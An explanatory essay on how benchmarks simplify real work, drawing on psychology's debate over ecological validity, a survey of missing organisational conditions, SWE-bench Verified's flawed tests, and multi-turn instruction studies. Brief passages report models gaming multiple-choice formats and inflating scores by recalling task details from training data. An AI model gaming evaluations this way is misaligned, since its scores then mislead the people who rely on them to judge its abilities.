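# Ecological validity of AI benchmarks: how simplifying a task changes what is measured

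## What is ecological validity, and what would it mean for a benchmark?

Ecological validity is how well test results hold under the conditions in which people do the work. Psychologists have argued about the term since the 1940s, mostly in connection with laboratory experiments. In artificial intelligence, the term applies to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and buyers use to compare models. A model that does well on a test of office work may do worse in an office, because the test is a simplified version of the work.

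Suppose two companies have merged, and a human resources employee has to settle the service dates of some staff, the dates from which the employer counts their years of employment. A benchmark version of this job might give the model a prompt, the merger agreement and a staff list. The model applies the rule for service dates and returns the dates, and a program compares them with a key that has one right answer.

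Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, describe the same job as it occurs at work. The answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some of these sources may conflict, and some of the information may be confidential. With a deadline approaching, it also matters whom the employee asks first. Working out the date may be trivial once the employee has gathered all the information.

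A benchmark designer simplifies the office task to turn it into a test item. The designer specifies in advance what the model has to do and what counts as done, so nobody has to work out what the request means. The designer also picks the two files that matter, so the model doesn't have to search for them or choose between conflicting sources. The situation stays fixed while the model works, so no one amends the agreement partway through the afternoon. The model doesn't have to balance careful checking against a deadline, or a colleague's question against confidentiality. Its answer is scored against a fixed key, whereas in the office the payroll department would have had to decide whether it could use the dates.

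Barres and colleagues, who build a taxonomy of such conditions, observe that these assumptions usually stay invisible because they are an unstated part of the format. They do not consider the assumptions a mistake. Holding the surroundings constant can be essential for isolating a technical ability. If a model gets a date wrong in the full version of the job, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether the model misapplied the rule or never found the agreement.

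### What a benchmark consists of

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised suite of curated datasets, specific tasks and predefined success metrics. Nobody can evaluate a system on every possible input or in every setting, so a benchmark uses a set of examples to represent the rest. For example, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks the mathematics benchmark GSM8K down into an ability (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (short answers to grade-school word problems) and a metric (whether the answer matches the key exactly).

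Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that work through a task in several steps using tools such as a file system, a browser or a code editor. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model the task, runs its commands and returns the results. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) averages each model's score over the reported agent runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of multi-step command-line work, to compare the models alone.

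An automatic grader scores the output without the judgement of the person who would use the work. It is either a program or a model following a rubric, which is a written list of criteria and the marks for each. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against an answer key, and 13.0% on human ratings.

Exact matching is easy to run and reproduce, but its scores can reflect things that nobody meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own rankings of models with those of HELM, an established evaluation suite. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed fairly well, with a mean rank correlation of 0.74 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). On four others, where models wrote free answers and a program looked for an exact match, the correlation was 0.25. It was probably lower because the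 two teams prompted the models differently, which changed the format of the answers. The comparison covered only three models, so the figures are rough.

### Where the term comes from

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined "ecological validity" with a narrower meaning than it has today. He studied how people and animals cope with uncertain evidence. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* explains his scheme with the example of guessing a stranger's age from cues such as grey hair or a way of walking. A cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the true age. Its correlation with the observer's guess is "cue utilization", and the match between the guess and the true age is "achievement". An observer who relies heavily on a cue with little ecological validity will guess badly.

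Representative design was a separate idea about how to set up experiments. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, gives its basic rule that researchers may generalise only to circumstances or objects they have sampled. Psychologists accepted this rule for participants but ignored it for everything else, which Brunswik called a double standard. Hammond's example is research on how well people judge one another's traits. A study might recruit several hundred judges but have them all judge the same person, then report a finding about how people judge others in general.

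Brunswik applied the same reasoning to rats. In most mazes of the 1930s, one path always led to a reward and the other never did. Brunswik objected in 1939 that paths to a goal in nature are seldom so reliable. He ran a study with probabilistic rewards and found that the degree of uncertainty affected learning, but the leading learning theorists were not persuaded. According to Hammond, experimental psychologists have since given two replies to representative design. One is that sampling situations is impossible, or at least difficult. The other is that they don't want to generalise beyond the experiment, only to test a hypothesis under the conditions it requires. Hammond thought that simulation would answer the first reply and called the second an impasse.

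*Keep it real*, a paper on method in cognitive neuroscience, explains that a diverse sample of situations should also preserve how conditions vary together, whereas the usual experiment manipulates a few hand-picked variables and may impose relations among them that do not occur naturally. In the merger, the employees whose records conflict may also be the ones whose files are confidential. A benchmark author who writes one item about conflicting records and another about confidentiality does not test that combination.

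By this standard, a representative benchmark of service-date work would draw at random from a list of cases that human resources departments actually handled, with the surrounding circumstances intact. Few benchmarks come close. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 17.1% drew at least some items at random from a defined space of tasks. Another 12.3% took all their items from readily accessible datasets. As an example of what can go wrong, the review describes a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A benchmark that reused its questions would not predict performance on larger numbers.

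Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, arrive at nearly the same rule from statistics. A model's average error on the test items is an estimate of its expected error on new items, provided that the items are independent of the model (it has not trained on them, for instance), come independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. These conditions license a conclusion about further items from that distribution and nothing wider. For any larger inference the two philosophers write

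M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measurements on a set of models F, A for additional assumptions and I for the inference. Five hundred tidy merger items would give a better estimate than fifty of how a model does on tidy merger items. They would say no more than the fifty about untidy ones, unless A includes a reason to think that the tidiness makes no difference.

The modern meaning of "ecological validity" came later. According to Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, the psychologist Martin Orne adapted the term to refer to whether experimental findings generalise outside the laboratory. In common use, the meaning then shifted towards whether an experiment resembles ordinary life. Hammond objected strongly that authors had taken the name of a correlation between a cue and the world, applied it to the aims of representative design, and dropped the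 sampling that representative design depended on. This left only the claim that a study was like the "real world", which Hammond considered "an absurd concept". AI research also uses the term in this looser sense. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) defines ecological validity as the extent to which a benchmark's tasks resemble real workflows, and cites Brunswik for the definition.

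Kihlstrom does not share the complaint and considers both uses legitimate, since the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) says that ideas evolve and that a wider meaning is not in itself a fault, though it also warns against using the term to tick a box for one's own research or to attack other people's. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, side with Hammond and ask researchers to specify the context they care about. That request seems right whatever one thinks of the term. "Real work" is too vague a target for a benchmark, but an evaluator can sample a specific kind of work, such as determining service dates after a merger in a firm where the records conflict.

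Brunswik's older sense of ecological validity is also still useful, because a buyer can treat a benchmark score as a cue to performance in deployment, which the buyer cannot yet observe. In this sense, the score's ecological validity is its correlation with deployment performance across systems, so the score can be tested like any other statistical predictor. The weight buyers give the score is cue utilization, which may not match the score's ecological validity.

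### Construct, external and predictive validity

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes an experiment in which models reached top scores on benchmarks of questions about chest X-rays without receiving any image. The wording of the questions probably gave the answers away. Those scores did not measure the ability to read X-rays, so the benchmarks had a problem with construct validity even before anyone asks whether the results would hold in hospitals.

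External validity is the extent to which results from one context generalise to another. Ecological validity, in the modern sense, is the special case in which the other context is the place where the work happens. If a model does equally well on tidy files from a second merger, its result has some external validity, but this doesn't show how the model would do in the office.

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later outcome that matters. *Ecological Validity of Virtual Reality Daily Living Activities Screening for Early Dementia* mentions a standard example from clinical psychology. Some patients perform normally on traditional tests of executive function, the ability to plan and control one's actions, but are clearly impaired in their daily lives, so their normal scores are poor predictors of how they will function.

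Clinicians have had to define ecological validity more carefully than most, because their patients return to daily life after the test. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* reports a distinction, due to Franzen and Wilhelm, between "verisimilitude", where the demands of a test resemble those of daily life, and "veridicality", where the score predicts how the patient functions in daily life. A reader can judge verisimilitude by looking at the test, but needs data on how patients functioned afterwards to judge veridicality.

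### Why looking realistic is not evidence of transfer

Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, distinguish realism, which is a property of methods, from validity, which is a property of results. More realistic methods may produce more valid results, but researchers have to show this by comparing laboratory data with data from outside the laboratory, which are often unavailable. Of the 118 engineering papers they examined with "ecological validity" in the title or abstract, 44 never used the term in the body and another 37 used it there without defining it.

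Realism can even mislead. In *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, Banaji and Crowder (1989) discuss an old dispute over whether people remember pleasant things best. Studies that used real memories, often of Christmas vacations, typically found that they do. Studies that used material made up in the laboratory found that people remember both pleasant and unpleasant items better than neutral ones. But people may go over happy holidays in their minds more often, and that rehearsal, rather than pleasantness itself, could explain the difference. Banaji and Crowder concluded that artificial methods are worth accepting if the results generalise. Their argument applies only partly to benchmarks, because they sought general principles of memory, while a firm choosing a model for its human resources department needs to know how it will perform in one setting.

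Genuine company letterhead and lifelike emails do little to establish a benchmark's ecological validity. If the folder contains only the two relevant files, the model doesn't have to search for them. A plain text exercise that withholds the merger agreement until the model requests it might predict office performance better, though this would also need checking. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) finds that developers rarely validate benchmarks against the deployment outcomes the scores are supposed to represent.

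A benchmark can also resemble real use in some respects but not others. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) distinguish the content that goes into a model, the task it performs and the context in which the interaction takes place. They changed only the context, sending the same prompts from nine benchmarks to seven systems through both the programming interface (API) that evaluators normally use and the chat website that the public uses. Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points lower on the website. They could not confirm that the API and the website used the same version of each model, so version differences may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, a buyer who relied on the API scores would, on average, have overestimated how well the systems performed on the website.

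### Level, ranking and rate of progress

How much a failure of transfer matters depends on what the score is used for. A score can support a claim about level (this system gets 80% of service dates right), ranking (this system is better than that one) or rate of progress (systems are improving by so many points a year). Suppose three successive models score 50, 70 and 90 on the tidy merger test, and 20, 25 and 30 in the office. The ranking is the same in both settings, but the test overstates every model's level, and the 40 points of progress on the test correspond to 10 in the office. If the office scores had been 20, 40 and 60, the test would still have overstated the levels, but its measure of progress in points would have been right.

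Brunswik's correlation is of limited help with this, because it stays the same if every score is halved or lowered by the same amount. A benchmark may therefore be an excellent cue to which system is better but a poor cue to how good any of them is. Graders can likewise agree on the order of results but disagree on how good they are. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, three AI judges following a rubric put 1,602 runs in nearly the same order (an agreement of 0.955, where 1 is perfect). Yet two of the nine models reached the rubric's mark of 8 on two judges' scores, and none did on the third's.

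Rankings can also differ between the API and the website. Across the nine benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study, the mean correlation between the two rankings was only 0.52. It was 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%. When scores are that close, a small change in conditions is enough to reorder the systems. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API but trailed it by 88.3% to 89.0% on the website.

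ImageNet, for years the main benchmark for programs that label photographs, provides an example of how well higher scores track progress. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) retested classifiers on newly collected photographs. On one version of the new test, the thirteen leading models each lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) kept the original photographs but reassessed their labels. Among the lower-scoring half of the models, accuracy on the original labels had a strong linear relation to accuracy on the reassessed ones. The relation was weaker among the top models, so an extra point on the leaderboard had become a less reliable sign of better image recognition.

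## Which conditions of real work do benchmarks leave out, and why?

A test item for the merger job leaves out most of what makes the job hard in the office. Barres and colleagues checked how common such omissions are in 522 benchmarks, using a list of working conditions they drew from organisation theory, the study of how firms divide and coordinate work.

A task can be technically difficult, organisationally difficult, both or neither. Technical difficulty is how hard the task is for someone who already has the objective, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to find these things, reconcile them or get them from other people. Calculating current stock from a firm's inventory system is easy in both respects. Solving a complex engineering problem from a complete specification is only technically hard, settling service dates after a merger is only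 organisationally hard, and designing a clinical trial for a new drug is both. Organisational difficulty comes less from the number of people involved than from how much they depend on one another. Two clerks who keep changing the same document need more coordination than ten who each process their own files.

### The six conditions

Interdependence is how much a task depends on other people's activities. Barres and colleagues take three forms of it from the organisation theorist James Thompson. In the pooled form, people work separately towards a common result, as the branches of a shop do. In the sequential form, one person's output is another's input. For example, payroll cannot calculate long-service pay until human resources has settled the dates. In the reciprocal form, each side has to keep adjusting to the other, as when a lawyer redrafts a contract while the client and opposing counsel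 negotiate its terms.

The information condition concerns where the necessary knowledge is, whether the sources agree, and whether anyone can put that knowledge into words. In the merger, an outside consultant may know something that the handbook omits, and an experienced administrator may spot a doubtful record without being able to explain how. A task with many documents does not meet this condition if the agent can open all of them without anyone's help.

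Authority covers who may request, decide, approve or overrule. A nurse cannot give even routine medication until a physician has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it. Formal authority can differ from real authority, as when a manager signs whatever the chief engineer recommends.

Timing includes deadlines, interruptions, waiting for other people and any order of steps the organisation imposes. For instance, an accountant may need a bank's reply before Friday's filing deadline and have to decide what to do while waiting.

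Incentives matter when people want different outcomes or when their actions have consequences for them. A sales manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's orders may press a colleague in finance to approve a discount that finance would rather refuse.

The last condition is that the surroundings change during the work in ways the agent did not cause. Barres and colleagues call this environmental dynamism. For example, a client may change the brief after a designer has finished half the drawings.

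Other researchers classify these conditions differently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks on a list of "messiness factors", while *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses just two dimensions, openness and persistence. Openness is how much of the relevant information and rules the agent has to discover for itself. Persistence is whether the agent's responsibility continues after it delivers a result, and none of the six conditions matches it exactly. A benchmark run on the merger ends when the model returns the dates, but an employee may dispute one of them a month later, and someone then has to reopen the file.

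### How many benchmarks include them

To sample the benchmarks that get the most attention, Barres and colleagues took 106 that two public indices track, 321 from conference papers that had won an award or a prominent slot on the programme, and 166 that at least two of five leading AI companies report when they release models. Some benchmarks belong to more than one group, so the sample contains 522.

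A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then read the paper behind each benchmark (or a web page if there was no paper). For each condition, it recorded whether the developers mention it, claim to include it or measure it. For example, developers mention authority if they remark anywhere that employees need approvals. They claim it if the benchmark's tasks, environment or grader involve approvals. They measure it if they report separately how well agents handled approvals, so that a reader can tell a missing approval from a wrong calculation. The model had to support every positive code with a quotation, and the researchers dropped any code whose quotation they could not find in the paper.

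Three examples show how the coding works. TheAgentCompany puts an agent to work in a simulated software firm, where one task is to persuade a simulated colleague to cut a request that exceeds the budget. That counts as a claim about incentives. Vending-Bench 2 gives the agent a vending business with hostile suppliers and late deliveries, which count as changing surroundings, but no managers or colleagues. τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose first author is also Barres, measures interdependence by comparing runs in which the agent acts alone with runs in which it has to guide a user. In the latter, success dropped by 18% for the model GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini.

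Developers mention at least one condition for 312 of the 522 benchmarks (60%), claim to include at least one for 118 (23%), and measure performance on at least one for 81 (16%). About half of the 118 include only one. Many developers evidently know about these conditions but leave them out of their tasks. The table gives the counts that Barres and colleagues report for each condition.

| Condition | Developers claim to include it | Of these, papers that describe a grader check | Most common form |
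|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | 19 (4%) | 5 (26%) | A human collaborator or a simulated user (6 each) |
| Information | 66 (13%) | 38 (58%) | Sources that conflict (25) |
| Authority | 27 (5%) | 15 (56%) | A written policy (11) |
| Timing | 34 (7%) | 16 (47%) | An order of steps set by a process (13) |
| Incentives | 44 (8%) | 4 (9%) | An adversary or attacker (12) |
| Change in the surroundings | 45 (9%) | 10 (22%) | A world that changes on its own (27) |

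A benchmark can include a condition without grading how the agent deals with it. The six rows add up to 235 claims. For 88 of those (37%), the paper describes a grader that checks the outcome. Incentives rank last. For example, a benchmark could feature a supplier who haggles and score only whether the goods arrived.

The benchmarks that include these conditions also use narrow forms of them. Colleagues hold the missing information in only 4 of the 66 benchmarks with an information condition, and only 2 of the 19 with interdependence involve colleagues in an organisation. The agent has to wait for another party in 3 of the 34 with a timing condition, and new requirements arrive midway in 8 of the 45 with changing surroundings. Very few of the 118 benchmarks would therefore require a model to work out whom to ask and then wait for a reply, as the human resources employee has to.

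A benchmark can be built around real professional work and still include none of these six conditions. Two well-known examples are GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which lack the conditions because the agent works alone and has the relevant files from the start. This does not lead Barres and colleagues to call them unrealistic, since some professional work is like this.

Organisational conditions are becoming more common in benchmarks. One of the 49 benchmarks from before 2023 includes such a condition, compared with 42 of the 129 (33%) from January to October 2026. Part of the rise comes from a larger share of agent benchmarks in the indices, rather than from a change in what researchers build. Barres and colleagues also coded 523 conference benchmarks that a language model had picked out as organisational or game-based from their titles and abstracts. Of these, 77% include at least one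 condition, so such tests exist, but few are prominent. Even in this group, colleagues or other members of an organisation hold the necessary knowledge in only 19 of the 272 benchmarks with an information condition.

These counts come from a model's coding of papers, not of the environments themselves, so they would miss a grader that checks approvals if the developers never wrote about it. This affects the grader figures most, so they are best read as minimums. The model could also overcount, because developers may describe a conflict of interest that an agent can safely ignore. When the researchers repeated the coding for 40 benchmarks, 94% of the claim codes agreed, which shows that the model is consistent but not that it is right. Two of the four researchers, Barres and Barton, work for Mercor, a company that builds benchmarks and stands to gain if buyers think existing ones are incomplete,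 but the team publishes its definitions and prompts so others can repeat the count. Measuring how much the missing conditions affect scores would require experiments that put those conditions back.

### Which jobs the tasks come from

A benchmark can also leave out a whole kind of work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, the US government's database of what jobs involve. They used a language model to match a sample of about 10,000 tasks to fields of work and to activities such as "getting information". Two human annotators matched 90 tasks by hand, and the model's matches agreed with theirs about 90% of the time.

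The benchmark tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Only 1.4% of the examples come from management and 0.3% from law, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, so a software agent could at least attempt it. Benchmarks also concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job's workers are weighted by how much the activity matters to the job. They rarely cover dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

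Coverage is higher if a kind of work only has to appear once to count. By that measure, the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the fields and 85.4% of the activities. GDPval does especially well, covering 47.8% of the fields and 58.5% of the activities with just 220 tasks. But it includes none of the six organisational conditions, so a benchmark can cover a wide range of occupations and still leave these conditions out.

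Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", meaning that developers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check. That is plausible, but their data show where the tasks cluster, not why developers chose them. They also note that people use software in almost every field, so an agent that writes it well could speed up other work, which is a better reason for the emphasis on programming.

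Convenience is easier to see in how developers obtain their test items. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, 31.2% included items written by a language model, and 27.0% took some, but not all, of their items from readily accessible datasets. Invented exercises, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe, appeared in 40.7% of the benchmarks and were the only kind of task in 28.5%. Developers who reuse an older dataset inherit its simplifications, which may have suited a different purpose. Only 31.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

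These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops before most of the recent agent benchmarks and excludes benchmarks that companies publish outside the main conferences.

### Why designers simplify

A benchmark should give comparable results when different people run it on different systems. If the benefits administrator in the merger were a real person, she might be more helpful on Tuesday than on Monday, and what she learned from working with the first model would help the second. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to measure performance reliably and fairly in a setting that other people can change. Designers often have a language model play the colleague or customer instead. This makes the test easier to repeat, but researchers have not settled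 whether simulated people are good stand-ins for real ones.

Benchmarks also leave out some conditions because they are hard to grade. A program can check thousands of dates against an answer key at almost no cost. But to judge whether a model consulted the right colleague first, someone would have to read the whole exchange, and a second reader might disagree. Bean and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between answer formats. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but models can game them and they rarely resemble actual use. Free text is more realistic but more expensive to evaluate. Cost may also explain why so few graders check how agents handle incentives, since it is much easier to write a rule for whether an agent followed a written policy than for whether it won a colleague's cooperation.

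Some simplifications make a test more accurate. Bean and colleagues advise developers to measure the ability they want to test and control for everything else. When GSM8K's developers tested their model on grade-school word problems, they gave it a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not count against its reasoning. For the same reason, someone who wants to know whether a model can apply the service-date rule should give it the right files. The result is misleading only if someone presents it as a measure of human resources work.

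Designers also need tasks that are just within reach of current models, because a test cannot distinguish between models or detect small improvements if they all score zero or all score near the top. In 2023, every model would probably have scored zero on a benchmark that required it to track down a former employee, wait for a reply and negotiate access to a confidential file. This reason for leaving out such conditions weakens as models improve. However, when models score near the top of a benchmark, developers have usually made the next one technically harder by requiring more specialised knowledge, longer reasoning or more steps, which spreads the scores out again but still has the agent working alone from a complete brief.

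### When an artificial test is good enough

*In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, argues that an experiment often does not need to resemble ordinary life. Mook points out that many experimenters are not trying to predict what people do outside the laboratory. They may be testing what a theory predicts will happen inside it, or showing that something can occur, "even if it rarely does".

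Banaji and Crowder quote Mook's discussion of Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys. Harlow gave the monkeys artificial mothers, some made of wire mesh with rubber nipples and one a terry-cloth cylinder warmed by a light bulb. The monkeys preferred the terry cloth, and Harlow used this preference to reject the theory that infants love their mothers because mothers relieve their hunger. He did not use it to predict what monkeys would do in a jungle, where they never meet such objects.

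Banaji and Crowder made a more ambitious defence of artificial methods, which they thought were often the best way to get results that hold outside the laboratory. In one set of experiments, people remembered fewer words at once if the words took longer to say. Two other researchers noticed that digit names take longer to say in Welsh than in English. They predicted that Welsh children would do worse than English children at repeating digits in an intelligence test, but not on other parts of the test, and field studies confirmed this. Natural settings, by contrast, differ from one another in so many uncontrolled ways that a result from one may not hold in the next. Banaji and Crowder's example is a study of memory for real traffic accidents, in which only 13 of 500 cases were usable. Scores on a benchmark that reproduced a single merger in every detail might similarly depend on that firm's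 filing habits.

This defence works for benchmarks when the question is whether a system can do something at all. A model that correctly applies a complicated service rule to tidy files can apply the rule, even if tidy files are rare in real work. An evaluator checking whether a model can do something dangerous may need only one such success. But the success must be genuine, unlike the top scores of the models that never received the chest X-rays.

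A failure on an artificial test can be informative too. Mook observed that artificial conditions sometimes strengthen a generalisation. A simplified benchmark can do this because it makes the task easier. A model that gets the dates wrong when given both files is unlikely to do better when it has to find the files first. There are exceptions, such as a model that fails only because it gets the required answer format wrong, or an office where a colleague would have caught the mistake.

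The defence fails when someone uses the score to predict how often a system will succeed at work. Suppose that a model applies the rule correctly in 90% of cases in which it has everything it needs. In the office it must first find the documents, which it manages in 70% of cases. It must then get an answer from the right person before the deadline, which it manages in 80% of the cases where it has found the documents. If every step is necessary, the share of jobs it completes correctly is

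0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504

or about half. The tidy benchmark estimates the 0.9 and provides no information about the other two numbers. Mook's argument offers no help here, because showing that something can occur leaves open how often it does.

One also cannot assume that laboratory results usually hold in the field. A 2012 study by Gregory Mitchell, quoted in Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019), examined 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results. Laboratory findings from industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, predicted field results most reliably. Findings from social psychology were the most likely to reverse direction in the field, and large effects held up better than medium or small ones. Since reliability varied so much between neighbouring branches of psychology, evidence that coding benchmarks predict performance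 in software firms would not show that benchmarks for human resources work are equally predictive.

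## What changes when the task is fully specified in advance?

In the office, the merger job might begin with one line from a manager: "Can you sort out the service dates for the new people?" The benchmark's specification names the staff, states which rule applies and gives the format for the answer. The model therefore doesn't have to ask which employees the manager means, or decide whether the goal is to find the date that matters for pensions or the one that matters for holiday entitlement. The specification also identifies the problem, whereas in the office nobody might have asked about service dates until an employee noticed that payroll had been using the wrong ones.

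A benchmark with such a complete brief therefore cannot test asking, choosing or noticing.

### From a GitHub issue to a test item

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of software repairs, illustrates how designers turn loosely specified work into fixed tasks. Its material comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share and work on code together. Someone reports a fault by posting an "issue", and the project's developers discuss what the program ought to do. One of them then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, usually with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. The developers may discuss the pull request too before they accept it.

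The original SWE-bench (2023) took resolved issues from 12 Python projects. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. A program then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed, and the other checks that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The agent doesn't see the tests or the pull request discussion.

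OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that the library ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they were missing something. The agent first has to decide whether this behaviour is a fault or intentional. The developers had decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test checks for a warning in the exact words, including the version numbers, that they had agreed on while discussing the pull request. An agent that had only the issue could hardly pass, however well it knew Python, whereas a new developer on the project could have asked the others.

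To remove such items, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each item from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped an item if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. The developers flagged 38.3% of the items for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other faults eliminated 68.3% of the items, and OpenAI kept 500 of the rest. It acknowledged that such a strict rule would also discard some sound items.

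GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set contained more easy items, but scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, so the original had underestimated how well models repair clearly described faults. However, the screening also removed cases where a developer would have had to find out what the person reporting the fault wanted. Unclear issues are unfair to an agent that has nobody to ask, but software maintainers deal with them routinely. The new benchmark therefore measured technical ability better but covered less of what software maintenance involves.

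Many unfair items survived the screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, mentions an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

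In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for an item from the code checker pylint require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something that was not in the description. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate faults, but the benchmark's description covered only one. Models often fixed that fault but failed the tests for the other two.

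Models can also learn the missing specification from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description did not explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model identified roughly which later version of the software had introduced the parameter. A model trained on the project's later history can score higher without being any better at repairing software. OpenAI said it stopped reporting the score because of this contamination and the flawed tests, and it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

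The newer benchmark had similar faults. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. It explains that developers write issues and pull requests to work with one another, often through long exchanges, and write the tests to check one particular change. The description, the accepted code and the tests therefore don't always match. In other words, the issue was never a complete specification, because the developers worked out part of it in conversation. (Whether they would accept the solutions that do pass the tests is a separate question.)

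### The same instructions, at once or in pieces

The screening changed which tasks were in the benchmark, so the rise in scores cannot be attributed to specification alone. Isolating the effect of specification requires matched variants, versions of one task that differ in a single condition. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) created such variants by changing when the model received its instructions.

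"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" splits 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The instructions cover six kinds of task, such as writing Python functions, querying databases and solving the word problems in GSM8K. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages supply the other facts one at a time. A second model plays the user and decides which piece to reveal next.

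Laban and colleagues ran 15 models on each instruction ten times per condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instructions came one piece at a time. Lost information does not explain the drop, because models that received all the pieces at once as a list kept 95.1% of their original score. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the instruction into just two pieces was enough to lower scores.

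The ten runs also show whether the models had become less able or less reliable. The researchers call a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction its aptitude, since this is what the model achieves on a good run. They define unreliability as

U = P90 − P10

where P90 and P10 are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. With the instructions in pieces, a good run and a bad run on the same task were about 50 points apart. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses and then rely on their earlier answers even after the user had supplied the right facts. One successful trial in conversation is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed.

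Specifying a task fully in advance can also change which model scores higher. On the Python tasks, OpenAI's o3 beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86.4 to 78.0 when the instructions were complete, but trailed it 53.0 to 65.6 when they came in pieces.

Later models still have this weakness, but estimates of its size vary. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 of the same tasks, and average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4%. When the simulated user also asked two questions about a requirement without changing it, accuracy dropped by another 4.4 points.

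*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) mainly studies requirements that change after the start, but one of its conditions only delays information. Losses in that condition were mostly much smaller. The table compares one OpenAI model from each study.

| Study | Model | Task | Accuracy, all at once | Accuracy, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Luna | Python functions | 96% | 93% |
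| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Luna | Word problems (GSM8K) | 95% | 77% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Luna | Database queries | 94% | 43% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Luna | Calls to software tools | 87% | 41% |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Word problems (GSM8K) | 99% | 96% |
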